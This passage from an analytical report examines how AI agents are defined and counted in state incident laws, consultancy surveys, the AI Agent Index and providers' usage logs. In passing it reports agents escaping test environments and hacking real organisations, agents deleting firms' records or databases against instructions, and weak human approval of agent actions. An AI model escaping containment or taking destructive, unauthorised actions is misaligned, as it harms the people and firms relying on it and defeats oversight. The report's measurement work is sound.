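|---|---|---|---|---|
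| Intruders steal a model's weights; no injury | No | No | Probably not | No: people directed it |
| An agent escapes a test and breaks into a server; no injury | Only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Probably the same | Yes |
| An office agent deletes a small firm's records | No | No | No | Yes, if the deletion is significant |

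The Illinois entries for the theft and the escape assume that Illinois defines an incident much as California does. Neither the accounting firm nor the software company is a frontier developer, so neither has to report under any of the three laws. The model's developer is covered, but a lost client database is not a critical safety incident. State data breach laws may not require a report either, since they generally cover outsiders obtaining personal data, not its deletion. The Belgian architects in the earlier example would probably have had to notify their data protection authority of a similar loss.

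If the office were a medical clinic and a patient were harmed because a doctor could not see a record of allergies, the model's developer might have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But the developer would first have to find out about the injury, and then decide whether an agent disobeying an instruction in an office counts as a "loss of control".

Illinois's audits could reveal some unreported events, since an auditor who checks how a developer handles incidents may find an escape that the developer judged not to be reportable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes that California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to receive assessments of catastrophic risk as well as incident reports. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, and these summaries might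 also mention escapes. Neither the audits nor the summaries would produce a comparable count unless the states specified what to count.

### Clear scope, few reports

Defining a law's scope by computing power and revenue avoids most of the arguments described so far, because a regulator does not need to decide whether Copilot was an agent or how much Kiro did on its own. A developer cannot avoid the law by calling its agent an assistant. Outsiders cannot easily check how much computing power a company used, but the company has records of it, and revenue appears in its accounts.

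However, computing power does not measure agency. Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can change a database is highly agentic. Their argument is right about statistics but weaker as a criticism of these laws, which mainly address catastrophic risks. A small model with access to one company's database can do serious damage there, but it is less likely than a state-of-the-art model to help anyone build a biological weapon.

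The harm requirement probably causes the laws to miss more agent incidents than the exclusion of small companies does. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites over the summer. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Removing the injury requirement for loss of control could add many escapes to the count. Lowering the revenue threshold would add none from the four named companies, because they are among the largest developers.

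Small deployers' losses are a separate gap, and they could add up without ever reaching a threshold. Suppose agents delete records at 100,000 small firms in one year, at an average cost of $20,000:

100,000 × $20,000 = $2 billion

The total is twice California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and no firm's loss comes close to it. If one faulty model update had caused all the deletions, someone could argue that they were one incident. The model would still have had to do something listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, such as evade its user's control. The same losses could therefore produce one report or none, depending on whether investigators found a common cause.

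There are good reasons not to make every small firm report. An accounting practice has no staff to write incident reports, and a state office that received 100,000 of them could miss the one that mattered. The laws may therefore be reasonable protection against catastrophe while producing poor statistics on agents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Even if the first summary contains none, thousands of escapes and many database deletions could still have occurred.

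Federal agencies could collect better data about their own agents without imposing new duties on small firms. CSIS recommends that NIST, the Defense Department's AI office and the White House budget office agree on a simple classification of agents and require defence agencies to use it in their inventories. For each system, agencies would record which tasks it is used for, what authority it has and where humans oversee it. The inventories would then show what kinds of agent the agencies use, but not how often those agents fail.

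Wider reporting also exposes companies to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. If a developer's agent escapes without hurting anyone, the developer can report it voluntarily under the October guidance and create that evidence, or report nothing and still comply with state law.

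## Business surveys of agent adoption

Business surveys about AI agents often let each respondent decide what counts as an agent. Every quarter, the consultancy KPMG surveys executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The share of companies that reported deploying AI agents went from 11% to 33% to 42% in the first three quarters of 2025, fell to 26% in the fourth, and was 54% in early 2026.

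### KPMG's question and answers

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) published the survey question "In what capacity is your organization engaging with AI agents?" Respondents could answer that they were exploring the possibility, piloting agents or deploying them.

| Quarter | Exploring | Piloting | Deployed | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 37% | 12% | 100 |
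| Q1 2025 | 25% | 65% | 11% | 130 |
| Q2 2025 | 10% | 57% | 33% | Not given |
| Q3 2025 | 2% | 55% | 42% | 130 |
| Q4 2025 | Not given | Not given | 26% | 130 |
| Q1 2026 | 14% | 30% | 54% | 237 |
| Q2 2026 | 10% | 35% | 53% | 204 |

The four US reports for 2025 contain no definition of an agent. In a press release that January, KPMG (2025) described agentic AI as tools that work independently and "adapt in real time", but did not say whether respondents saw that description.

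The threshold for "deployed" is also low. The second-quarter edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) reports that the 33% had deployed "at least some agents", so a company with one agent in one department counts as much as a company with thousands. The trade publication CIO Dive nevertheless described the same 33% as having reached "full-scale deployment".

The deployment question also doesn't measure how much the agents do on their own. In the third-quarter edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 61% of respondents said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require a human in the loop. If only agents working without that oversight counted, the share with agents deployed would probably have been well below the reported 42%.

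### The fall from 42% to 26%

The fourth-quarter report, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026), compares the 26% only with the first quarter's 11% and describes it as "more than double". The accompanying press release, KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), mentions the fall from 42% but adds that the new figure does not reflect what the firm sees among leading companies. By March 2026, KPMG no longer cited either the 42% or the 26%. Its *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) describes a rise from 12% to 33% to 54%, and dates the 33% to 2024, a year too early.

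Chance alone probably does not explain the fall. With 130 respondents, the 42% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, and the 26% has one of about 7.5. The margin for the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 130 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.11

The 16-point fall exceeds this 11-point margin. But the formula is valid only if both samples were drawn at random from the same population, which KPMG does not claim.

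A real decline this large is hard to believe, because about 38% of the companies with agents would have had to withdraw all of them within a few months, and the share with agents would then have had to double by March. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 49% of respondents said they had delayed or scaled back agent deployments when the costs began to outweigh the benefits. But a company that goes from ten agents to six still has agents deployed.

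Steve Chase, who leads KPMG's AI work, offered another explanation in the press release, saying that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If so, the figure could have fallen without any change in companies' software, because executives who counted a chatbot as an agent in September could have left it out in December. This is plausible because the survey let respondents decide what counted as an agent, but Chase presented it as an observation about leaders, not as a survey result. He did not say that KPMG had changed its own definition or question, and none of KPMG's documents shows such a change in 2025.

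The sample may have changed too. In the same quarter, KPMG (2026) also surveyed at least 100 executives in each of three industries and found that 40% of banks, 36% of technology, media and telecommunications companies, and 24% of asset managers and private equity firms had deployed agents. A sample that was two-thirds banks and one-third asset managers would give 35%, and the reverse mix would give 29%. A change in the mix of industries could therefore account for several points of the 16-point fall, though not easily for all of it.

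The data tables in KPMG's fourth-quarter press release total 305 respondents instead of 130, and their percentages match the combined answers of the three industry samples. Those samples together would give about 33%, so the headline figure of 26% evidently comes from somewhere else. If KPMG had published 33%, the fall from the third quarter would have been nine points, which is within the margin of error.

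Answers to other questions jumped in the same quarter. The share of leaders who agreed that new AI-native companies were taking market share in their industry rose from 14% to 76%, and the share whose companies had changed entry-level hiring because of agents rose from 18% to 64%. Opinions and hiring practices rarely change that fast across large companies. More likely, KPMG reached different kinds of respondents or asked its questions differently.

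The industry figures kept swinging in 2026. Among asset managers and private equity firms, deployment rose from 24% to 39% in the first quarter, then fell to 19% in the second, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). With about 100 respondents each time, the second swing is also too large to be explained by chance. This further weakens the case that deployment really fell in late 2025, because the survey's figures can apparently move by 20 points in either direction between quarters.

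### How 26% became 54%

The survey's answer options changed when the figure rose to 54%. The US survey had become part of a global one, and KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) lists six options instead of the previous three: exploring, piloting, deploying, scaling agents across several functions, orchestrating several agents across workflows, and developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

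KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) gets its 54% by adding the last four options: 40% were deploying or scaling, 9% were orchestrating, and 6% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. These figures add up to 55%, a difference KPMG attributes to rounding. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) gives the Q1 figure as 55%.

A company that is still developing a multi-agent system may have no agents in use, and might have chosen "piloting" under the old question. Leaving that group out lowers the total to 49%, so counting it explains only a small part of the rise from 26%. The new question also offered four answers beyond piloting instead of one, which may have encouraged people to choose one of them. The sample was also larger, and KPMG may have recruited it differently for the global survey. These differences make it unsafe to conclude that deployment doubled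 in a quarter.

The global survey of 2,110 executives shows how much the total depends on which answers count.

| Answers counted as "using agents" | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Deploying, scaling or orchestrating | 41% |
| The same, plus developing or implementing multi-agent systems | 58% |
| The same, plus piloting | 75% |
| The same, plus exploring | 97% |

KPMG seems to have used the third of these rules itself. It asked 1,588 respondents which functions "have deployed agentic AI". They made up 75% of the sample, which matches the share that was at least piloting. The same practice could explain an odd result in KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), where 95% of technology departments were using agents but only 42% of companies had deployed any. Both figures can be right only if the first includes pilots or leaves out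 companies without agents.

KPMG's surveys can also produce different adoption figures. On 24 June 2026, KPMG announced that 53% of large US companies had deployed agents. The same day, the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported on a different KPMG survey, in which 88% of 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries said they had integrated agentic AI into their systems (*报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中*, 2026). Technology executives are more likely than other leaders to know about small deployments, and "integrated into systems" could describe a feature that came with software the company already had.

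The newest figure for large companies comes from *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026), which reports that 62% were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026. This again includes companies that may not have any agents in use. Blake also writes that the use of multi-agent systems quadrupled, from 6% across 2025 to 25%. But in KPMG's second-quarter report, 18% of companies were already orchestrating several agents and 6% were developing multi-agent systems, or 24% together. The apparent quadrupling may come from comparing one category with the sum of two.

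### What a printed definition changes

McKinsey, another consultancy, defines agents in its 2025 survey as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that can act in the real world, "planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade magazine article. This excludes software that only follows fixed rules and chatbots that only answer questions. The definition is much narrower than the one in McKinsey's material for the public, which appears to include chatbots.

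The definition of an agent does not specify what counts as using one. In the 2025 survey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and 23% said theirs were scaling them somewhere in the business. Either figure could be reported as the adoption rate, although the first is 2.7 times the second.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the 2026 edition had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that the share of these large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. A survey limited to large companies, like KPMG's US series, would therefore show rapid growth, while a survey of small companies would show none.

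In spring 2026, KPMG and McKinsey reported agent adoption of 53% and 40% for companies of similar size. Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different stages of adoption. The KPMG answers closest to McKinsey's "scaling" are scaling across functions (29%) and orchestrating several agents (18%), which total 47%, seven points above McKinsey's figure. McKinsey's definition of "agent" may explain some of the remaining gap, but so may the samples. KPMG's figure comes only from senior leaders in the United States, whereas McKinsey surveys people at many levels around the world. The published results don't show how much each of these differences contributes.

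Even when a survey defines "agent", the answers depend on how specific the question is. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, but only 10% said they were scaling AI agents in software engineering. Some of the difference may come from coding agents used by IT departments, since 12% reported scaling agents in IT. Respondents may also recognise a coding tool more readily when the question names it than when it refers to "AI agents" in general.

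McKinsey has also changed what it counts as using AI at all. According to a footnote described in McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*, a company in 2017 had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it had to have built at least one AI capability into its processes or products, and since 2020 it has only had to adopt AI in one function. The footnote lets readers see when the definition changed, whereas KPMG provides no equivalent note for its change from three answers to six.

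### Agent washing

Suppliers can also change the adoption figures through agent washing, which means relabelling older software, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as agents. Many companies depend on their suppliers' labels. In early 2025, 67% of KPMG's respondents planned to buy pre-built agents, and another 27% planned to combine bought agents with their own. If a supplier renames its chatbot an agent, its customers can say in good faith that they have deployed an agent.

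The best-known estimate of how many agentic AI vendors are genuine comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company. In June 2025 it put the number at only about 130 out of thousands. Its announcement did not list the 130 or describe the test Gartner used, so nobody outside the company can check the number or say what a looser test would have given. The announcement also included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investments, but their answers could not show which products were real agents.

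Even an accurate count of vendors would not show how much agent washing inflates adoption. Most companies that report using agents could be using genuine ones if the 130 genuine vendors include the largest suppliers, but most could be using mislabeled products if the 130 are mostly small specialists. Gartner's widely quoted forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 does not show this either. Blake attributes the expected cancellations to unclear value and poor governance, which can also end a project built on a genuine agent.

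Agent washing would also fit Chase's account of the fall to 26%. Executives might have accepted suppliers' labels in the summer and become more sceptical by the winter, in which case 42% was too high and 26% was a correction. No published result tests this. Testing it would require a survey that asked the same companies what their software does, such as whether it can change records or send messages without a person approving each step.

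### Surveys of agent incidents

When a survey asks companies whether they have had an agent incident, respondents may decide for themselves what "agent" and "incident" mean. One security manager might report only a deleted database. Another might include an agent's failed attempt to open a forbidden file, and a third might include a chatbot's wrong answer. If the survey combines these replies, it is unclear what its total counts.

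The result is also a share of companies, which says little about how often a single agent fails. If each agent has the same independent chance of an incident in a year, then:

share of companies with an incident = 1 − (1 − chance per agent)^(number of agents)

In the invented example below, each agent has a 2% chance per year of an incident under a strict definition, and a 5% chance under a looser one that includes blocked attempts.

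| Agents per company | Strict definition | Looser definition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 35 | 51% | 83% |

The agents are equally reliable in all four cells. A headline that half of companies have had an agent incident could therefore mean that agents are unsafe, that companies run many of them, or that the survey counted minor events. The percentage also depends on whether it covers all companies or only those with agents. If 51% of companies with agents report an incident and 60% of all companies have agents, then about 31% of all companies have agents and report an incident.

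Survey sponsors often have something to sell. KPMG and McKinsey advise companies on adopting AI, so they benefit from high adoption figures, although KPMG did publish the 26% figure. Security companies benefit when customers worry about agents. Blake cites a 2026 report by Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to company systems. In that report, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on what data agents can access, but companies often failed to enforce those policies through technical controls.

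Such a finding could be true despite the commercial interest behind it, and weak enforcement is a believable problem, since Amazon's engineers had let Kiro make changes without the usual second approval. But near-unanimous agreement suggests that "formal policy" covered almost anything, from detailed rules for each agent to a paragraph in a staff handbook. A loose definition of an incident would also inflate the share of companies reporting one.

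## The AI Agent Index and measurements from usage logs

Researchers can apply one written definition of "agent" themselves, either to a list of products or to records of what agents did, instead of asking executives what they call an agent. *The AI Agent Index*, a register of products, listed 67 systems at the end of 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) listed only 30 a year later, although the market had grown.

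### Why the second edition is smaller

| Criterion | First edition (end of 2024) | Second edition (end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics | At least Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale |
| Planning | One of the four characteristics, with no fixed test | At least three tool calls in a row without help, from a general instruction |
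| Effect on the world | One of the four characteristics, with no fixed test | Can change things on a computer and choose its own tools |
| Range of tasks | Varied, open-ended tasks, which could all be in one field | General-purpose; coding-only or legal-only agents excluded |
| Importance | No requirement | Popular with the public, or from a developer that is worth $1 billion or belongs to certain industry groups or safety agreements |
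| Availability | Product or competitive open-source system, plus a few unreleased ones at the editors' discretion | Product open to the public |
| Set-up | Development frameworks excluded unless built around a qualifying system | Works with little configuration and no programming skill |

The new rules removed whole groups of systems. Academic labs had built 18 of the original 67, and few academic projects would pass the tests of importance and easy set-up. The rule against specialised agents probably removed many more, because 50 of the 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use. This rule also seems to have excluded Replit's agent and Kiro, which were among the 95 candidates for the second edition. A researcher who matched incidents to the index would therefore find no entry for the products involved in two of the best-known agent failures.

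The criteria also became looser in one respect. The first edition left out many customer service systems and IBM's watsonx because they were no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, its example of a system that was not agentic enough. The second includes 13 platforms on which businesses build agents, including a version of watsonx. It also includes ChatGPT, which had gained new tools since the first edition.

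The fall from 67 to 30 therefore reflects a decision to study fewer systems in more depth, with 45 fields of information on each instead of 33. Other evidence suggests that the number of agents has grown. Of the 30 products, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, and one online directory listed more than 600 agents. Measuring the growth would require applying the same criteria to both years, which neither edition does.

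### How much safety information is missing

For each product, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information in eight safety fields, such as guardrails, internal test results and outside testing. They found none in 135 of the 240 fields (56%). The share varies widely by product type.

| Products included | Fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |
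| 5 browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| 13 business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| All 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |
| All except business platforms | 66 of 136 | 49% |

Most safety information is missing for the full list of products, but that claim would narrowly be false if the editors had left out business platforms. Much of the information would still be missing, so the choice of products affects the headline claim more than the underlying concern.

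Other shares from the index depend even more on the denominator. Four products have published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. That is 13% of all 30 products, but on the AI Agent Index website the denominator is the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, which gives 31%. Comparing editions is also risky. Five systems disclosed internal safety evaluations in the first edition and five disclosed results in the second, so the share rose from 7% to 17% mostly because the list became shorter.

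A safeguard may exist even if its field is empty, because the researchers used only public information and companies gave substantive comments on just four of the 30 entries. One of the eight fields covers known incidents and vulnerabilities, and an empty entry there may be a good sign.

### One product at two autonomy levels

The second edition also grades autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, on which Level 5 is the most autonomous. Chat assistants are mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. Business platforms get two grades. They are at Level 1 or 2 while an employee is designing an agent, because the platform's AI suggests steps and the employee makes the decisions. The finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, because an event such as a new email can start it without anyone present.

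HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents from templates, has one of the widest ranges of autonomy levels. Staufer and colleagues rate it at Levels 1 to 3 during design and at Level 5 when a change in the data triggers the finished agent. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents in background workflows can run without it. If a register graded platforms at the design stage, none would be at Level 4 or above. If it graded them after deployment, Breeze would be at Level 5, and the index names six other platforms whose agents can complete a task with no human involvement.

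The two grades describe different activities, so neither is wrong. The deployed level matters more for safety tracking because harms such as deleted customer records happen when the agent is in use.

Even the minimum level of autonomy for inclusion is open to interpretation. Staufer and colleagues require a system to do most tasks independently while relying on a person for critical decisions, wording they take from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They equate this with Feng and colleagues' Level 2, at which the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The first description seems to require more autonomy than the second, so two editors could reasonably disagree about whether to include a borderline product.

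A single product can also cover most of the scale. Claude Code ranges from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on whether the user asks only for a plan or lets it act without approval. The index shows which settings exist, but usage logs are needed to find out which ones people choose.

### Anthropic's count of actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. This definition is broader than the index's because it sets no minimum for planning or generality. Anthropic used two datasets. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies build on Claude. Anthropic could not reliably group these calls into sessions, so it counted each call separately. The second dataset came from Claude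 Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of the distribution barely changed over those months, so the near doubling applies only to the longest turns. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

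As users gained experience with Claude Code, one measure of human involvement fell and another rose. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

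Claude classified each call in the API sample. It labeled 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

The 0.8% sounds negligible, but it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample:

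0.008 × 998,481 ≈ 8,000

The share of irreversible activity also depends on whether actions or tasks are counted. If an agent reads and edits 199 files and then emails a customer for each task, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but every task includes one. Coding agents make many small edits per task, so they make up a larger share of a sample of tool calls than of a sample of tasks.

### When software approves the actions

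The meaning of Anthropic's approval figures changed in August 2026, when the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. An automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and manual approval returns if the check keeps blocking the agent.

If Anthropic repeated its earlier measurement, it would probably find far more sessions without manual approval, even if users trusted the agent no more than before. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this increase would count as greater autonomy because the scale is based on the user's role. Someone who counted the automated check as oversight might say little had changed.

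Human approval had often been a formality anyway, with users accepting 97% of the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, the result suggests that a "human in the loop" figure is a poor measure of how many mistakes people would catch.

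Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm was therefore less common in the more autonomous flagged sessions, the reverse of the crude pattern in Kumar and colleagues' registry. The comparison may not hold for all sessions, because it covers only flagged ones. Users also chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

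### Public tools, browser requests and product labels

Other researchers have counted the tools that developers make available to agents. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as a calendar or a web browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines agents as systems built on large language models with tools to access and change their surroundings. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with 81% of the model's labels.

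Action tools were 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads count installations and don't show how often agents used a tool afterward. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that sends email and nine that read it, each download counts as one action and nine readings, regardless of which tools the agent uses.

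The 65% is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%. Editing a file is an action under Stein's definition, but the user can usually undo it.

Stein's data also show that growth in one kind of tool can look more alarming than it is. Public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools apparently did not become a larger share of what developers offered.

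*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture of agent use, based on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. It defines agents as assistants that autonomously pursue a user's goals by planning and taking several steps to affect real environments. The data cover millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries between July and October 2025. Productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent, and 55% of requests were for personal use.

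Many of these requests involved little change to the agent's environment, even though Yang and colleagues stress an agent's ability to modify it. Common tasks included summarising research, searching for research and filtering products. Staufer and colleagues put Comet at Levels 4 to 5, so it can be highly autonomous even when the task is harmless, such as comparing shoes.

Usage averages also depend on when the sample is taken. People who got Comet on its first day made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October. An average from the early months would have greatly overstated how much a typical later user relied on the agent.

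The main use that researchers find for agents depends heavily on where they look. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads in Stein's data, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls in Anthropic's. In Comet, programming is not among the subtopics with more than 5% of requests. All three findings can be right because the data cover different users, such as developers who install MCP servers and students who use browsers.

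OpenAI's researchers mostly used a simpler test, the name of the product. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, treat Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational, but they also report how often each used a tool. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did. Suppose people made 100 million requests to ChatGPT and 5 million to Codex. Counting by product gives 5 million agent requests. Counting by tool use gives about 25 million:

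(0.219 × 100 million) + (0.603 × 5 million) ≈ 25 million

Most of the requests in the second count would come from the product that the first count leaves out. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is also an imperfect sign of agency, because a simple conversation may include a web search.

The result again depends on the unit counted. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex over four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Among business customers, the figures were 17.3% of users and 63.3% of tokens. A headline writer could use any of these four figures as the agentic share of AI use.

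Some of the study's most striking results also come from a narrow group. The share of individual Codex users who submitted a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries, so the result excludes companies that keep their data private.

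### What the records leave out

| Source | What adds one to the count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | A public, general-purpose product | Specialist and in-house agents; how people use the product |
| Anthropic | A tool call or a Claude Code turn | Agents that run on other companies' models |
| Stein | A public tool or a server download | Private tools; whether an agent ever used the tool |
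| Yang and colleagues | A user or a request | Every agent except Comet's |
| Johnston and colleagues | A user, a turn or a token | Agents outside OpenAI's products |

Private deployments are the hardest to see. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied them using 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, with cases such as insurance claims and human resources. Stein cites its finding that 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. That suggests much less autonomy than the index gives many products, but Yang and colleagues describe the survey as unrepresentative. Only 35 respondents said how many people used their agents, so the survey gives little idea of total use.

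It would be hard to fill the gap by combining the companies' logs, because tool calls, turns and requests are different units and some agents use several companies' models. Nine of the products in the 2025 index let the customer choose among providers. If an agent plans a task with one company's model and carries it out with another's, each company's logs cover only part of the work.

Providers also cannot reliably see what happens after a tool call. Anthropic could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered went through, whether some of the riskiest actions were only tests, or whether a person reviewed the result later. A command to delete a database may look the same in a log whether the database is a disposable copy or a company's only customer records. A log of Replit's commands would have shown the deletion, but not that Jason Lemkin later got his data back.

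## Operational definitions for tracking agent safety

Anyone who wants to track agent safety from year to year needs an operational definition, meaning a written rule that people can apply to a case and get an answer. It has to meet four requirements:

- Different coders reach the same answer. Telukunta and colleagues' two models often did not, mostly because they disagreed about what counts as multi-step behaviour.
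- The rule works for ordinary use as well as for incidents. Otherwise the two halves of a rate cover different systems.
- Renaming a product does not change the answer.
- The results stay comparable over time, even if the rule changes.

A rule that counts a system as an agent whenever its maker calls it one would meet some of these requirements and still be useless. Two coders would almost always agree, and they could apply the rule to usage figures as easily as to incidents. But a company could add its system to the statistics or remove it just by changing the description on its website.

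CSIS describes vendors that call basic automation an "agent" to make it sound transformational, and others that present powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants to avoid scrutiny. Both practices make agents look safer, because relabelled automation adds harmless use to the denominator of an incident rate and the failures of disguised agents are missing from the numerator.

### A fixed definition, levels or recorded properties

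There are three main ways to write the rule. The ratings in the table are judgements, because nobody has tested the approaches against each other.

| Requirement | One fixed definition | Graded levels | Recorded properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from different coders | Weak for borderline systems | Weak near the boundary between two levels | Probably better, because each question is narrower |
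| Works for incidents and ordinary use | Only if usage logs contain the deciding facts | Only if usage logs contain the deciding facts | Yes, if developers log the same properties for ordinary use |
| Survives renaming | Yes, if the rule ignores the product's label | Yes, if the rule ignores the product's label | Yes |
| Comparable over time | Coders must return to the sources after every change | Coders must return to the sources after every change | Analysts can apply a new definition to old records |

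A fixed definition gives a single total, which most readers want. But a database that stores only "agent" or "not an agent" doesn't record why each case was classified that way. NIST's January 2026 request leaves out agents that only read. If NIST decided to include them, a researcher who had followed that request would have to find and reread every rejected case.

Levels keep more information, but each level still combines several facts. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 includes both an agent that reads web pages all night and one that can delete a company's records. It also does not distinguish unchecked actions from those checked by software, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

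The form could instead record a system's properties and leave out the word "agent". Five properties would cover most of the disputes so far: the tools available, the authority the system held, the approval it needed, the number of steps between human checks, and whether its actions were reversible. An analyst could then apply a definition by searching the records for cases that fit it, such as "could change data, and nobody approved this action". Another analyst could run a different search on the same records, and each could reproduce the other's count.

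Coders can still disagree about what counts as a "step" or when an action is "reversible", but each dispute is about one fact, and readers can see which one. Someone also has to choose the search that produces the headline number, and should publish that search beside the number.

Each property of an agent needs two values, one for what was possible and one for what happened. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts from universities and companies what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. The paper distinguishes the autonomy that designers intended from the "effective autonomy" during the event, and the tools an agent could have used from those it did use. It compares this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need.

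Calculating incident rates requires distinguishing actual values from possible ones. Incident records should include the actual values because they explain the event. Exposure depends on the possible values, so it includes use in which an agent could have deleted a database but didn't.

### What companies would have to keep

CSIS proposes a classification for US defence agencies that also avoids asking whether a system is an agent. It asks six questions:

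- Does the system generate options, route information or carry out decisions?
- What can it start by itself, and what needs a person's approval?
- Does it work in a team with people or with other agents?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
- How do design choices and work processes at different times shape its output?
- Which human routines does it disrupt?

The list is based on the idea that agency comes from how an organisation combines software, people and rules. The answers for the same program could therefore differ between two offices, which suits a record of events. The first three questions could become fields with a fixed set of answers. Responsibility is harder to code, because a coder who assigned it for the Kiro outage would be taking sides between Amazon and the newspaper's sources. A record could instead state who blames whom. The last two questions would help an investigator,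 but two coders would probably answer them differently for the same office.

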